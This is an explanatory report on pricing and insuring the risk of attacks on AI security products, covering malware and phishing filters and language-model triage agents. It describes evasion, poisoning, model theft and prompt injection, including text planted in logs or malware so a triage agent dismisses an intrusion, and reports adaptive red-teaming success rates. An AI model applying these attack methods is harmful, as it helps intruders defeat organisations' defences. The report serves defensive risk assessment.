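# Measuring and Insuring the Risk of Attacks on AI Security Systems

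## AI security systems, their attackers, and who can bear the loss

An AI security system is a security product whose decisions depend on a machine-learning model, a program that learns its rules from example data instead of having a programmer write them. Malware detectors, phishing filters, fraud monitors and face checks all work this way, and vendors now also sell language-model agents that investigate alerts. These products can break down like any other software, but they can also fail because someone has worked out how to mislead them. An organisation that relies on one therefore needs to put a monetary value on the risk of failure, and may try to pass part of that risk to an insurer, the vendor, or anyone else a contract or court makes responsible.

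### What the systems do

The simplest AI security systems classify things as harmful or harmless. A malware classifier computes a score from a file's features and blocks the file if the score passes a threshold. A phishing filter does the same with emails or web pages. Lowering the threshold lets fewer attacks through (false negatives) but blocks more legitimate emails (false positives). Some products send uncertain cases to people. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends analysts every page on which its models are uncertain.

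An anomaly detector learns what normal logins, network traffic or payments look like and flags whatever departs from them. Many banks look for fraud this way. Because normal behaviour changes over time, the operator has to keep retraining the model on new data, some of which comes from attackers.

Language-model agents now do work that until recently fell to human analysts. Large organisations run a security operations centre, a team that watches for intrusions. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be real compromises. An agent takes an alert, queries the logs, looks up how important the affected machine is, and then closes or escalates the alert. The prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) could only read data, and it logged every decision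 with its reasons. Commercial products are going further. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an industry moving from chat assistants towards agents that choose their own steps.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Yet the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used one for parts of incident response, including alerts about an account logging in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. The size of a possible loss depends more on the tool's permissions than on the model. A triage tool that can only recommend leaves the last step to a person, whereas an agent that can lock accounts or disconnect servers can cause damage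 directly.

### How attackers defeat them

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as when a criminal alters malware until a detector classes it as harmless. Real attackers often do this with simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 pages that a phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had doctored to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

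Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or looks up, so that the model later makes the errors the attacker wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter into passing later malicious mail. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Security products are more exposed than most because many of them update continuously on material that attackers send.

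In model theft, an attacker submits many queries to a model and uses the answers to train a working copy. Researchers built such a copy of the email protection sold by the security company Proofpoint and used what they learned from it to get past the real product. Their demonstration led to no known criminal attack. The vendor loses intellectual property, but the greater risk is to its customers, because an attacker with a copy can practice evading the product without any defender seeing the failed attempts.

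In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. This works because language models receive their instructions and their data through the same channel. In security work, getting the text to the model takes the attacker little extra effort. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an intruder writes part of the victim's logs simply by attacking, since the logs record the web addresses the intruder requests and the usernames they try. In their tests on one older model without access to tools, text planted in those fields could lead the model to call an attack harmless or leave it out of a summary.

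Some malware writers now include text meant to manipulate AI analysis tools. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described one such sample, which looked experimental and failed against some models. A year later, SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* documented Mac spyware, which the company links to North Korea, containing fake system-failure messages meant to make a triage agent treat its own session as unreliable. Both companies sell security products and gain from attention to new threats. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, relayed a third case, in which the developer had added passages about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently so that an AI tool would refuse to read on. Conventional detection methods still worked on that file. These samples indicate what attackers are trying, but they are weak evidence of how often the attempts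 succeed. By August 2026, the trade press was reporting that criminals were developing tools for such attacks (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

### Two routes from attack to loss

An attack on an AI security system can cost money by making the system miss an attack on something else. For example, an email filter lets through a phishing message, an employee gives away a password, and a thief empties an account. Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the face checks of the identity service ID.me, as part of a 2.5 million dollar unemployment-benefit fraud. Swiss Re, a reinsurer with a commercial interest in the subject, describes in *AI getting hacked* a 2018 case in which two Chinese citizens tricked the facial recognition of a government tax system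 and stole 77 million dollars.

The other route is to use the system itself to cause harm. A hijacked agent may run the attacker's code or copy out data it has permission to read. One manager whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried that an agent might wrongly block a business partner or isolate a critical server. The manager was thinking of accidental errors, but an attacker who can plant text in the agent's input could try to cause the same result.

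A missed attack and a hijacked agent differ in how large the loss can grow and in what a claimant has to prove. When a detector misses an attack, the loss can be as large as the ransomware or fraud can cause, and a claimant who blames the detector must argue that a working one would have stopped the attack. When an agent is hijacked, the permissions the customer granted it largely determine how large the loss can be, and the damage is more directly linked to the product.

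Tuning the product to miss fewer attacks also makes it raise more false alarms, and vice versa. Most of the practitioners interviewed thought that language models should lean towards false alarms, because a missed attack does far more harm than an alert that an analyst reads and discards. That holds while a person checks the alert. Once the agent acts on its own verdicts, a false alarm does harm too. The harm may be small, such as a wrongly locked account that, one analyst noted, an administrator can unlock the next day, or it may be as serious as a stopped production line.

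### Risk as a range of losses

People often speak of a risk as if it were one number. For insurance and budgeting it is a distribution: a list of possible yearly losses, each with its probability. Two quantities generate it. Frequency is how many losses occur in a year, and severity is how much each one costs. If *N* is the number of losses and *X* the cost of one, the expected annual loss is

E[*N*] × E[*X*],

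provided that frequency and severity are independent of each other.

Two firms with the same average loss can face very different risks. Suppose one firm suffers ten small frauds a year at 20,000 dollars each, and another faces a 1% chance each year of a single 20 million dollar loss. Both have an expected annual loss of 200,000 dollars. The first can pay for its losses out of its budget. The second has about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of going ten years without a loss. It may conclude that its defences are excellent, and a single loss could then bankrupt it. The firms differ in the tail of the distribution, the rare and very large losses, and this tail is the main reason people buy insurance.

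An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim under stated conditions, is only one part of an estimate of expected losses. The estimate also depends on how often attackers try, what other controls catch, and what a successful attack costs the victim. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, divide that cost into the immediate impact and the longer-term costs of repairs, lost revenue during downtime, departing customers, lawsuits and fines. An estimate that counts only repairs will therefore be too low.

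### Four responses, and what transfer can do

Breier and colleagues list four standard responses to a risk: avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. They observed in 2020 that machine-learning researchers worked almost entirely on reducing risk, by building sturdier models. A company with a triage agent could avoid some risk by never giving the agent the power to disconnect servers. It could reduce risk through better training, tighter permissions and human approval of serious steps. It could transfer risk through a contract that makes someone else pay, which may be an insurance policy, a warranty (the vendor's promise of a payment or remedy if the product fails in a stated way) or an indemnity (a promise to bear another party's loss or legal claim). The company accepts whatever risk remains, knowingly or not.

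Some general advice on reducing the risk of attacks is poorly suited to security products. Swiss Re recommends keeping models off the internet and feeding them only trusted data, while granting that this is not always possible. It might be possible for a credit-scoring model, but malware detectors and phishing filters have to examine files and mail from untrusted sources. Because these products cannot avoid hostile input, it becomes more important to limit what a fooled system can do and to decide who pays for the losses.

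In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer uses an AI triage agent in its own operations, which makes it the deployer. A security vendor built the agent on a language model from a separate model provider. An intruder plants text in the logs, the agent closes the alert, and ransomware halts the factory at a cost of 12 million dollars. The manufacturer's cyber policy has a retention of 1 million dollars, which the manufacturer bears first, and a limit of 5 million, the most the insurer pays after that. The vendor's contract caps its liability at 500,000 dollars. A reinsurer, which insures insurers, has agreed to carry half of whatever the insurer pays.

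| Party | Final share of the loss | What fixes the share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $6.5 million | The retention, plus $6 million above the limit, less $0.5 million from the vendor |
| Security vendor | $0.5 million | The liability cap |
| Model provider | Nothing | No contract with the deployer, and no indemnity to the vendor |
| Insurer | $2.5 million | The limit, less the reinsurer's half |
| Reinsurer | $2.5 million | Its agreed half |

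Each figure depends on wording and on facts that the parties may dispute. The insurer might refuse the claim, because disputes over which policy covers an attack on an AI system are common. If it pays, it may be able to take over the manufacturer's claim against the vendor, a right called subrogation, though the cap would normally limit that claim as well. The vendor might also be insured. Swiss Re expects claims from machine-learning failures to reach professional indemnity and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover faulty professional services, and also casualty policies where people are harmed. A managed service, which runs security operations for other organisations, is often involved too; ten of the 25 practitioners in the interviews worked for one.

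The people in the middle of this chain do not know who would be held responsible. A US security chief asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the manager, the chief or the vendor would answer for a model's mistake, and said of customers hit by ransomware, "They won't care about fancy tech. They want accountability."

The model provider pays nothing in the example, yet many other products may depend on its model. Vassilev and colleagues note that a small number of general-purpose models support a wide range of applications. A weakness in one of them can therefore affect customers of several vendors at once. Insurers call this build-up of losses from one shared cause accumulation. It worries the reinsurer most, because a reinsurer covers shares of many insurers' losses.

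### An opponent who adapts

Every payment in the table comes after the ransomware has run. Transferring the risk changes who bears the financial loss, but the factory still stops and the records are still stolen. It can also make an attack more likely through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers also face adverse selection, because a deployer that privately knows its agent has sweeping permissions has more reason to buy cover than a careful one.

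Fire insurance copes with both of these problems because fires do not adapt to sprinklers, last decade's fires are a fair guide to next year's, and houses in different towns mostly burn independently. Ordinary software failure is similar in one respect, since a bug does its damage when a user happens upon the wrong input, whereas an attacker searches for that input. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one research team tailored attacks to 13 published defences and bypassed them all. They stress that most protections for machine learning rest on trial and error, without the mathematical guarantees available in cryptography. Attackers can also reuse a weakness once it is found. Researchers discovered a "universal" evasion of Cylance's malware detector, a method that works across many different files, and such a flaw exposes every customer who runs the same model.

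Adaptive attackers, who observe a defence and change their method or target in response, also make expected loss harder to estimate. They use a successful method more often and against richer victims, so frequency and severity rise together, and multiplying their averages understates the expected loss. Years without a claim may mean only that nobody had yet attempted an attack.

Unlike fires, attackers weigh whether an attack is worth the effort. Breier and colleagues describe attackers ranging from hobbyists with few resources to state-sponsored teams with almost unlimited ones. Across most of that range, an imperfect defence is worth buying if it makes an attack more trouble than it is worth. It is harder to price what a deterred attacker does next. If the attacker moves on to a less careful firm, the first deployer's risk falls, but an insurer that covers both firms may see no fall in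 its losses.

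## How often attacks on AI security systems succeed

An attack success rate means little without the test conditions, because a deployer could conclude from one test that the risk is negligible and from another test of the same model that a successful attack is nearly certain. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published test results for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 in a system card, a document describing a developer's evaluations of a new model. When testers replayed known prompt injections, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. An attack program that had trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts. When the program was given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 31 of them.

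### What the rate depends on

Researchers usually sort attackers by what they know. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, from a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attacks that always worked with full knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time with realistic, imperfect knowledge. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker a partial view of the model Gemini 3.8 Flash by letting it read the model's written reasoning, and the attacker's success rate rose from 27% to 39%.

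Whether an attacker can practise depends on their access to the security system. Anyone who buys an antivirus program can test malware against it in private as often as they like, but outsiders can learn much less about a hosted mail filter. Test designers have to choose which of these situations to simulate. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes scoring injections on varied conversations that the attacker has not seen. Anthropic's attack program trained on the same scenarios it was later scored on, which favours the attacker.

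An attacker's success depends on skill as well as the number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues built a swarm of 16 language-model agents that shared notes and could query the target 320 times per scenario. Within the first 150 queries, swarms running on three weaker Gemini models never beat Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model in the test. A swarm running on Argon beat it in 13 of 100 scenarios. A success rate therefore applies to a particular attacker and defender, and it can go out of date when better attack tools appear, even if the product stays the same.

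Definitions of success also vary. For malware, *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes the share of samples that the detector no longer calls malware from the share that it puts in the harmless category the attacker wanted. Defenders care more about recall, the proportion of malware that the detector still catches. A fair test also checks that the altered file still runs, because a broken file does no harm. For agents, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's chosen action, and separately measures whether the agent still completes the user's task. Without the second measure, an agent that refused all work would get a perfect security score.

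An attack's success rate can vary several-fold depending on the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, distinguishes attacks that only corrupt the agent's answer from attacks that make it change something in an application. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded in 41% of tasks and the second in 8%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. For a triage agent, a corrupted answer would mean dismissing a real intrusion as harmless, while an unwanted change might mean locking an account or disconnecting a server. If the browser results also hold for triage agents, attackers will find it easier to make them miss an intrusion than to make them do damage.

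### From one attempt to many

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and that no attempt affects another. Each one fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can therefore be more likely than not to succeed if the attacker can easily repeat it.

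Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose one customer in a hundred has set up a product so badly that a certain attack always works, and the other 99 are immune. The average success rate is again 1%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen customer have a 1% chance of causing a breach, not the 63% that the formula gives. When targets differ in this way, using the average rate in the formula overstates the chance of a breach, because many of the successes are repeat breaches of the same targets. But an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, and then the success rate for first attempts understates the rate for later ones.

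Both errors show up in recent tests. *BrowseSafe++* gave the attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The attacker started with a fixed injection and revised it. The table compares the outcomes with the formula's predictions. The rate per attempt for *BrowseSafe++* is the success rate of the original injection, and for Anthropic's coding test it is the average over all 200 attempts. Probes are classifiers that inspect incoming text for hidden instructions.

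| Test and target | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 31% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 without probes | 9.26% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

The original injections succeeded less often against GPT-5.5 than against Sonnet 5, but once the attacker adapted, attacks succeeded far more often against GPT-5.5. The first-attempt rates therefore did not predict which model was more vulnerable to a persistent attacker or how often such an attacker would succeed.

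*IterInject* (2026) found a similar effect of feedback in 992 cases across four models. The attacker succeeded in 635 cases, 616 of them only after revising its first injection. On average it needed about three tries. But feedback did not help in an early experiment for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where an attacker with ten turns to learn from did no better than ten independent repeats of the first turn. That experiment tested jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and its attacker may have been poor at using what it learned.

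### Malware detectors and phishing filters

The best-known bypass of a machine-learning malware detector dates from 2019, when Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini studied the antivirus product Cylance. Its maker had added a list of trusted software to reduce false alarms. The two researchers found that adding text associated with trusted programs to malicious files made the product classify the files as harmless. They told the vendor, which took countermeasures. Raff and colleagues point out that this was a rediscovery of the "good word" attack, which researchers had described for spam filters in 2005. Antivirus software is so exposed to attacks like this because vendors sell it to home users, which lets anyone take it apart.

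Newer tests automate the search. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) used a team of language-model agents to alter malware and ran it 90 times against each of seven commercial products. The evasion rate ranged from 20% for Elastic Security to 88% for Windows Defender, averaging 61%. The researchers left the successful samples on internet-connected machines for a month, which gave the vendors time to analyse them, and then tested them again. The average had fallen only to 53%. The rate fell most for Kaspersky's product, from 56% to 41%, and barely changed for McAfee's. The second measurement matters as much to a deployer as the first because it indicates how long an intruder can keep using a file that has evaded detection.

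*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) had reported a more reassuring result a few months earlier. Of ten leading antivirus products, most resisted the study's altered malware well, but some of the 70 engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many products at once, were highly vulnerable. The two studies used different attack tools, which is probably the main reason their results differ.

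Attacks succeed much more often against bare classifiers than against complete products. *REPLICANT* (2026) ran 379,680 attacks on malware classifiers, varying the type of model, the file features it used and the period of its training data. Against one common type of model, the five methods compared succeeded between 88% and 100% of the time when the attacker practised on a model that matched the target. Random changes alone succeeded 91% of the time. Commercial products surround the classifier with other checks, so a deployer should not use these rates, or a vendor's statistics for a bare model, to judge a whole product.

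Phishing filters are harder to test from outside. The previous section described 100 doctored pages that researchers found among 4,600 that a detector was uncertain about. That figure, about 2%, is the share of uncertain pages that someone had manipulated, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The sample also leaves out pages that fooled the detector completely, because the detector was not uncertain about them. In the Proofpoint case, researchers copied a mail filter's model and evaded it, but Raff and colleagues note that the attack left several other parts of the detection system untouched. An email that evades the model may therefore still be blocked.

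### Language-model agents

For its fixed test, Anthropic relied on Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 injections that had worked on several models and tried them in 37 scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the best competing model and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1, but it also published the model's worse results against the trained attacker, which reverse part of the ranking. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed injections, at 4.8% within 15 attempts, but better against the trained attacker, which succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Opus 5 and 9.3% on Fable 5.1. The second test covered only coding tasks, which may explain some of the difference. A security vendor that chose between the two models by the fixed benchmark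 could still pick the one that a determined attacker beats more often.

Sonnet 5 did best in that coding test, with breaches in 7 of 40 scenarios, and was also the most resistant of the seven agents in *BrowseSafe++*. The two results together are better evidence of its resistance than either alone. But 40 scenarios is a small sample. If they were a random draw from all possible scenarios, Fable 5.1's 31 breaches would be compatible with a true breach rate of about 62% to 88%.

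An agent's exposure also depends on how it interacts with other software. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 found no successful injection in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a graphical interface, attacks succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. A security agent that operates an analyst's screen may therefore carry a different risk from one that queries a log database, even if both run on the same model.

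Kurakin and colleagues investigated whether low attack success rates on fixed tests meant that developers had solved prompt injection. Human attackers had almost stopped finding weaknesses, and injections from Gray Swan's competitions worked on recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. The agent swarm, with its full budget, still succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. It succeeded in 90 against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99 against three Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A security vendor that runs one of these downloadable models to keep customers' logs in-house needs protection that doesn't depend on the model.

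These rates were probably higher because the researchers switched off the filters Google runs outside the model, and because the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, which a model is less likely to refuse. In a separate test with the filters on and a limit of 25 queries, a version of the attacker succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers do not know the target's set-up and they risk being detected each time they try. These obstacles protect security products less than most products. An attacker can buy the same product, or rent the same underlying model, and practise on it. A failed injection in a log may also go largely unnoticed among tens of thousands of daily alerts.

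These figures go out of date quickly as new models are released, and a one-year insurance policy could easily outlast the model the insurer assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November.

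### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Every rate so far comes from attacks that somebody tried. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about attacks that nobody has tried. Most research treats an evasion attack as a small change *δ* to an input *x*, and measures the size of the change with a norm, a formula for distance. The attack works if the model's verdict *f* changes. A certificate proves that no change up to size *ε* can do this:

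*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Within that distance, neither the attacker's skill nor the number of attempts makes any difference.

Randomised smoothing, a widely used method, classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the majority verdict. Suppose the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and at least a share *q* of all possible noisy copies would receive the same verdict, where *q* is more than half. Then no change to the input smaller than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*q*) can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.99, this certified distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A program can only sample the noisy copies, so it has to estimate *q*, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

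The proof is sound, but the distance it uses may have little to do with what an attacker can change. Appending megabytes of meaningless data to a malicious program is an enormous change by any norm but doesn't affect how the program runs, while altering one byte in the wrong place may stop it altogether. A fraudster can completely rewrite a phishing email and keep its purpose. In prompt injection, the attacker often writes the entire field that the model reads, so there is no original text to stay close to. A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, even if it is wrong, as when a detector already classifies a piece of malware as safe.

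Some guarantees better match what attackers can actually do. Raff and colleagues point to malware detectors designed around knowledge of the specific problem. In one such design, adding content to a file can never lower its suspicion score, which rules out the Cylance trick. The design does not stop an attacker who removes or disguises the suspicious parts. An insurer given a certificate as evidence of safety would have to ask which changes it covers and whether a criminal could make others instead.

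### Laboratory rates and field evidence

Field reports contain no success rate because nobody counts the attempts. In August 2026 the security organisation OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the most serious threat to applications built on language models, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that there had been few incidents. Raff and colleagues had also found few in 2023, when they examined eight published cases of "real-world" attacks on machine learning, taken mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Most were academic experiments or weaknesses that outsiders had disclosed to the victim. Only one, the Chinese tax fraud, involved criminals stealing money.

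Attackers may have had little need for such methods. Raff and colleagues observe that criminals can hide malware from antivirus products with cheap, widely available packing tools, which disguise a file's contents and require no knowledge of machine learning. Other controls in a complete defence also catch some of what the model misses. Both points suggest that laboratory success rates overstate current losses.

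However, some successful attacks may go unrecorded. A victim who discovers ransomware may never learn that a detector had judged the file harmless, or that an AI agent had closed the alert after reading a planted sentence. Companies also have little incentive to publicise such failures. A low count of incidents is therefore weak evidence of a low success rate, especially for products that fail by missing attacks. Laboratory tests can indicate what would happen if a capable attacker tried, while field data give a rough idea of how often anyone has. A deployer needs both to estimate losses, and must keep them separate. A later section describes scoring systems that combine such rates with judgements about how practical an attack is.

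### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should not pay for a robust model, meaning one that an adversary cannot easily subvert. Such models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The argument rests on a break-even calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *s* the share of inputs that are attacks. Every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

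*z* = *sA*.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, falling to 94.05%, before it does more harm than good, even ignoring the cost of training. On 20,000 alerts a day, a loss of 0.95 points means 190 more mistakes a day, whether or not anyone attacks.

Errors in security do not all cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If an error on an attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary one, their equation gives

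*z* = *rsA* / (1 − *s* + *rs*).

The robust model's permissible loss of accuracy is 8.7 points at *r* = 10 and 48 points at *r* = 100. Ratios of this size are realistic because missed attacks cost so much more than false alarms. But if only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the permissible loss at *r* = 100 falls to about 0.94 points. The result depends almost entirely on the cost ratio and the share of inputs that are attacks, and few deployers know either number. The share of attacks is also unlikely to stay fixed when attackers adapt.

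Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model rather than making the model itself robust. An operator can require users to register before querying the model, add rules written by people, and retrain often enough that attacks prepared against an earlier version stop working. The tax office could have required fingerprints or in-person registration. Random audits also measure how common attacks are. If analysts thoroughly check 3,000 randomly chosen verdicts and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of inputs, provided they would have recognised one.

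These measures suit some security products better than others. A mail filter, for example, cannot require registration as a bank can. To prevent poisoning, Raff and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures that reveal any later tampering with training data, but these do little for a spam filter trained partly on mail that attackers wrote. The paper also lists cases in which robust models remain necessary or advisable: software that customers run on their own machines, suppliers whose models other companies build into their products, and organisations such as banks and governments that attract determined attackers. Antivirus vendors fall under the first and many security companies under the second. Given these exceptions, the paper's argument applies more to a typical business that uses machine learning than to the makers of AI security systems.

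Its case is stronger for language-model agents, which barely existed as products in 2023, because no developer has a fully robust model to offer. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that no model is completely immune and said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. Kurakin and colleagues likewise conclude that defenders should not rely on hardening the model alone. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested additional layers of defence. Without defences, 73.2% of attacks succeeded. Content filtering reduced this to 41.0%, clearer separation of instructions from data to 23.4%, and the complete set of defences to 8.7%.

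Persistent attackers recover some of that gain. In Anthropic's coding test, probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by 78%, but the number of scenarios with at least one breach fell by only 42%, from 31 to 18. A vendor that quotes the first figure is describing how much harder attacks become more than how safe the customer is. Filters have this weakness because they too must recognise an attack. Kurakin and colleagues report that researchers in 2025 defeated twelve popular defences for language models by adapting their attacks to them, raising attack success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

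Limits on an agent's permissions still hold when the agent is fooled, because they do not depend on recognising an attack. But a triage agent must be able to dismiss alerts to save its operators work, so these limits cannot stop an attacker from persuading it to dismiss the wrong one.

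## Scoring attacks by feasibility and impact

An attack's success rate is not enough to judge the risk it poses to a deployer. Poisoning, for example, may work almost every time in a laboratory, but only for an attacker who can write to the training data. Scoring systems therefore combine the success rate with judgements about how feasible the attack is against a particular system and how much harm it would do there. The resulting score, usually from 0 to 10, can help a security team decide what to fix first, but an insurer cannot calculate a price from it.

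### From a questionnaire to a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automated system for people who know their product but not the research on attacks. The user answers 33 questions about one product and one type of attacker, such as an employee or an outsider. Four questions describe the model and its data. Eleven ask how severe certain harms would be, from wrong verdicts on chosen inputs to theft of the training data. The other 18 cover conditions that an attack may require, such as seeing the model's verdicts or altering its training data. FRAME converts the answers on harms and conditions to numbers between 0 and 1.

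A table prepared with expert help links each attack to the conditions it needs and the harms it can do. To get the feasibility *F* of an attack, FRAME multiplies the scores *c* of its conditions:

*F* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ.

Attacks that need many conditions therefore tend to score low, and a single impossible condition reduces feasibility to zero. FRAME also uses rules to remove attacks that the answers exclude. For instance, if outsiders can see only whether an email arrived, it drops every attack that needs the filter's confidence score. FRAME then takes the logarithm of *F* to keep extreme values from dominating, and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.

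The success rate *R* comes from published papers. FRAME searches a dataset for the same kind of attack on a similar system. If nothing matches exactly, it loosens the criteria step by step and takes an average that gives closer matches more weight. The likelihood *L* of an attack is its rescaled feasibility times its success rate. FRAME calculates this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a disguise worn in front of a camera, and combines the two:

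*L* = 1 − (1 − *L*digital) × (1 − *L*physical).

The final score is 10 × *L* × *I*, where *I* measures the impact.

### A worked example for an email filter

Shapira and colleagues assessed several products, including a malware classifier for email. They assumed an outside attacker who sends many versions of a malicious email and observes which ones arrive. The company's answers are confidential, so the inputs here are invented.

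Suppose that sending emails is very easy and scores 1, while the attack's other three conditions (visible verdicts, weak checks on incoming data and features that the attacker can work around) score 0.5 each. Feasibility is then 0.125. If the most feasible attack on the list has 0.5 and the least feasible has 0.0005, the rescaled value is

(log 0.125 − log 0.0005) / (log 0.5 − log 0.0005) ≈ 0.80.

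Suppose also that attacks succeeded 96% of the time on closely matching systems and 72% of the time on looser matches, and that FRAME gives the close matches three times as much weight. The weighted success rate is then 90%, and the likelihood is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

The impact formula appears to contain an error. For harms with severities *s*, the paper prints

*I* = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₙ),

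and states that *I* increases with the number and severity of the harms. The printed formula does the opposite. If the filter's owner gives a missed malicious email the maximum severity of 1, the impact is zero and so is the final score. A "1 −" is probably missing:

*I* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₙ).

With this correction, the attack scores 7.2 at a severity of 1 and 5.8 at a severity of 0.8.

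The published scores fit the corrected formula. Trial-and-error evasion scored 7.48 for the email filter and 5.984 for a model that ranks product reviews, exactly 0.8 times as much. The corrected formula would produce this ratio if the email filter's owner had rated the harm "very high" (1), the review model's owner had rated it "high" (0.8), and the likelihoods were equal. A model that ranks product photos also scored 7.48, and one that ranks search results also scored 5.984. If this reading is right, FRAME used the same likelihood for four quite different systems, and the email filter's score contains little evidence specific to email filters.

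The ranking can depend on a single answer. The three highest-ranked attacks on the email filter were all forms of evasion, with scores of 7.48, 6.867 and 6.481. Reconstructing private emails from the training data came fourth, at 6.222. If the filter's owner had rated a missed malicious email "high" instead of "very high", the evasion scores would have dropped to between 5.2 and 6.0, and reconstruction would have ranked first.

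Scores from different products are also hard to compare, because the most feasible attack on each list gets a rescaled feasibility of 1, however difficult it is. A deployer who made every attack harder could therefore see little change in the scores.

### The evidence behind FRAME

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on the email filter, three e-commerce models and two systems that manage communications networks. The people who worked on each system agreed that the attacks FRAME ranked highest belonged at the top. Three experts in attacks on machine learning rated FRAME's overall accuracy between 8 and 10 out of 10, averaging 9. For individual attacks, the average ratings were 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

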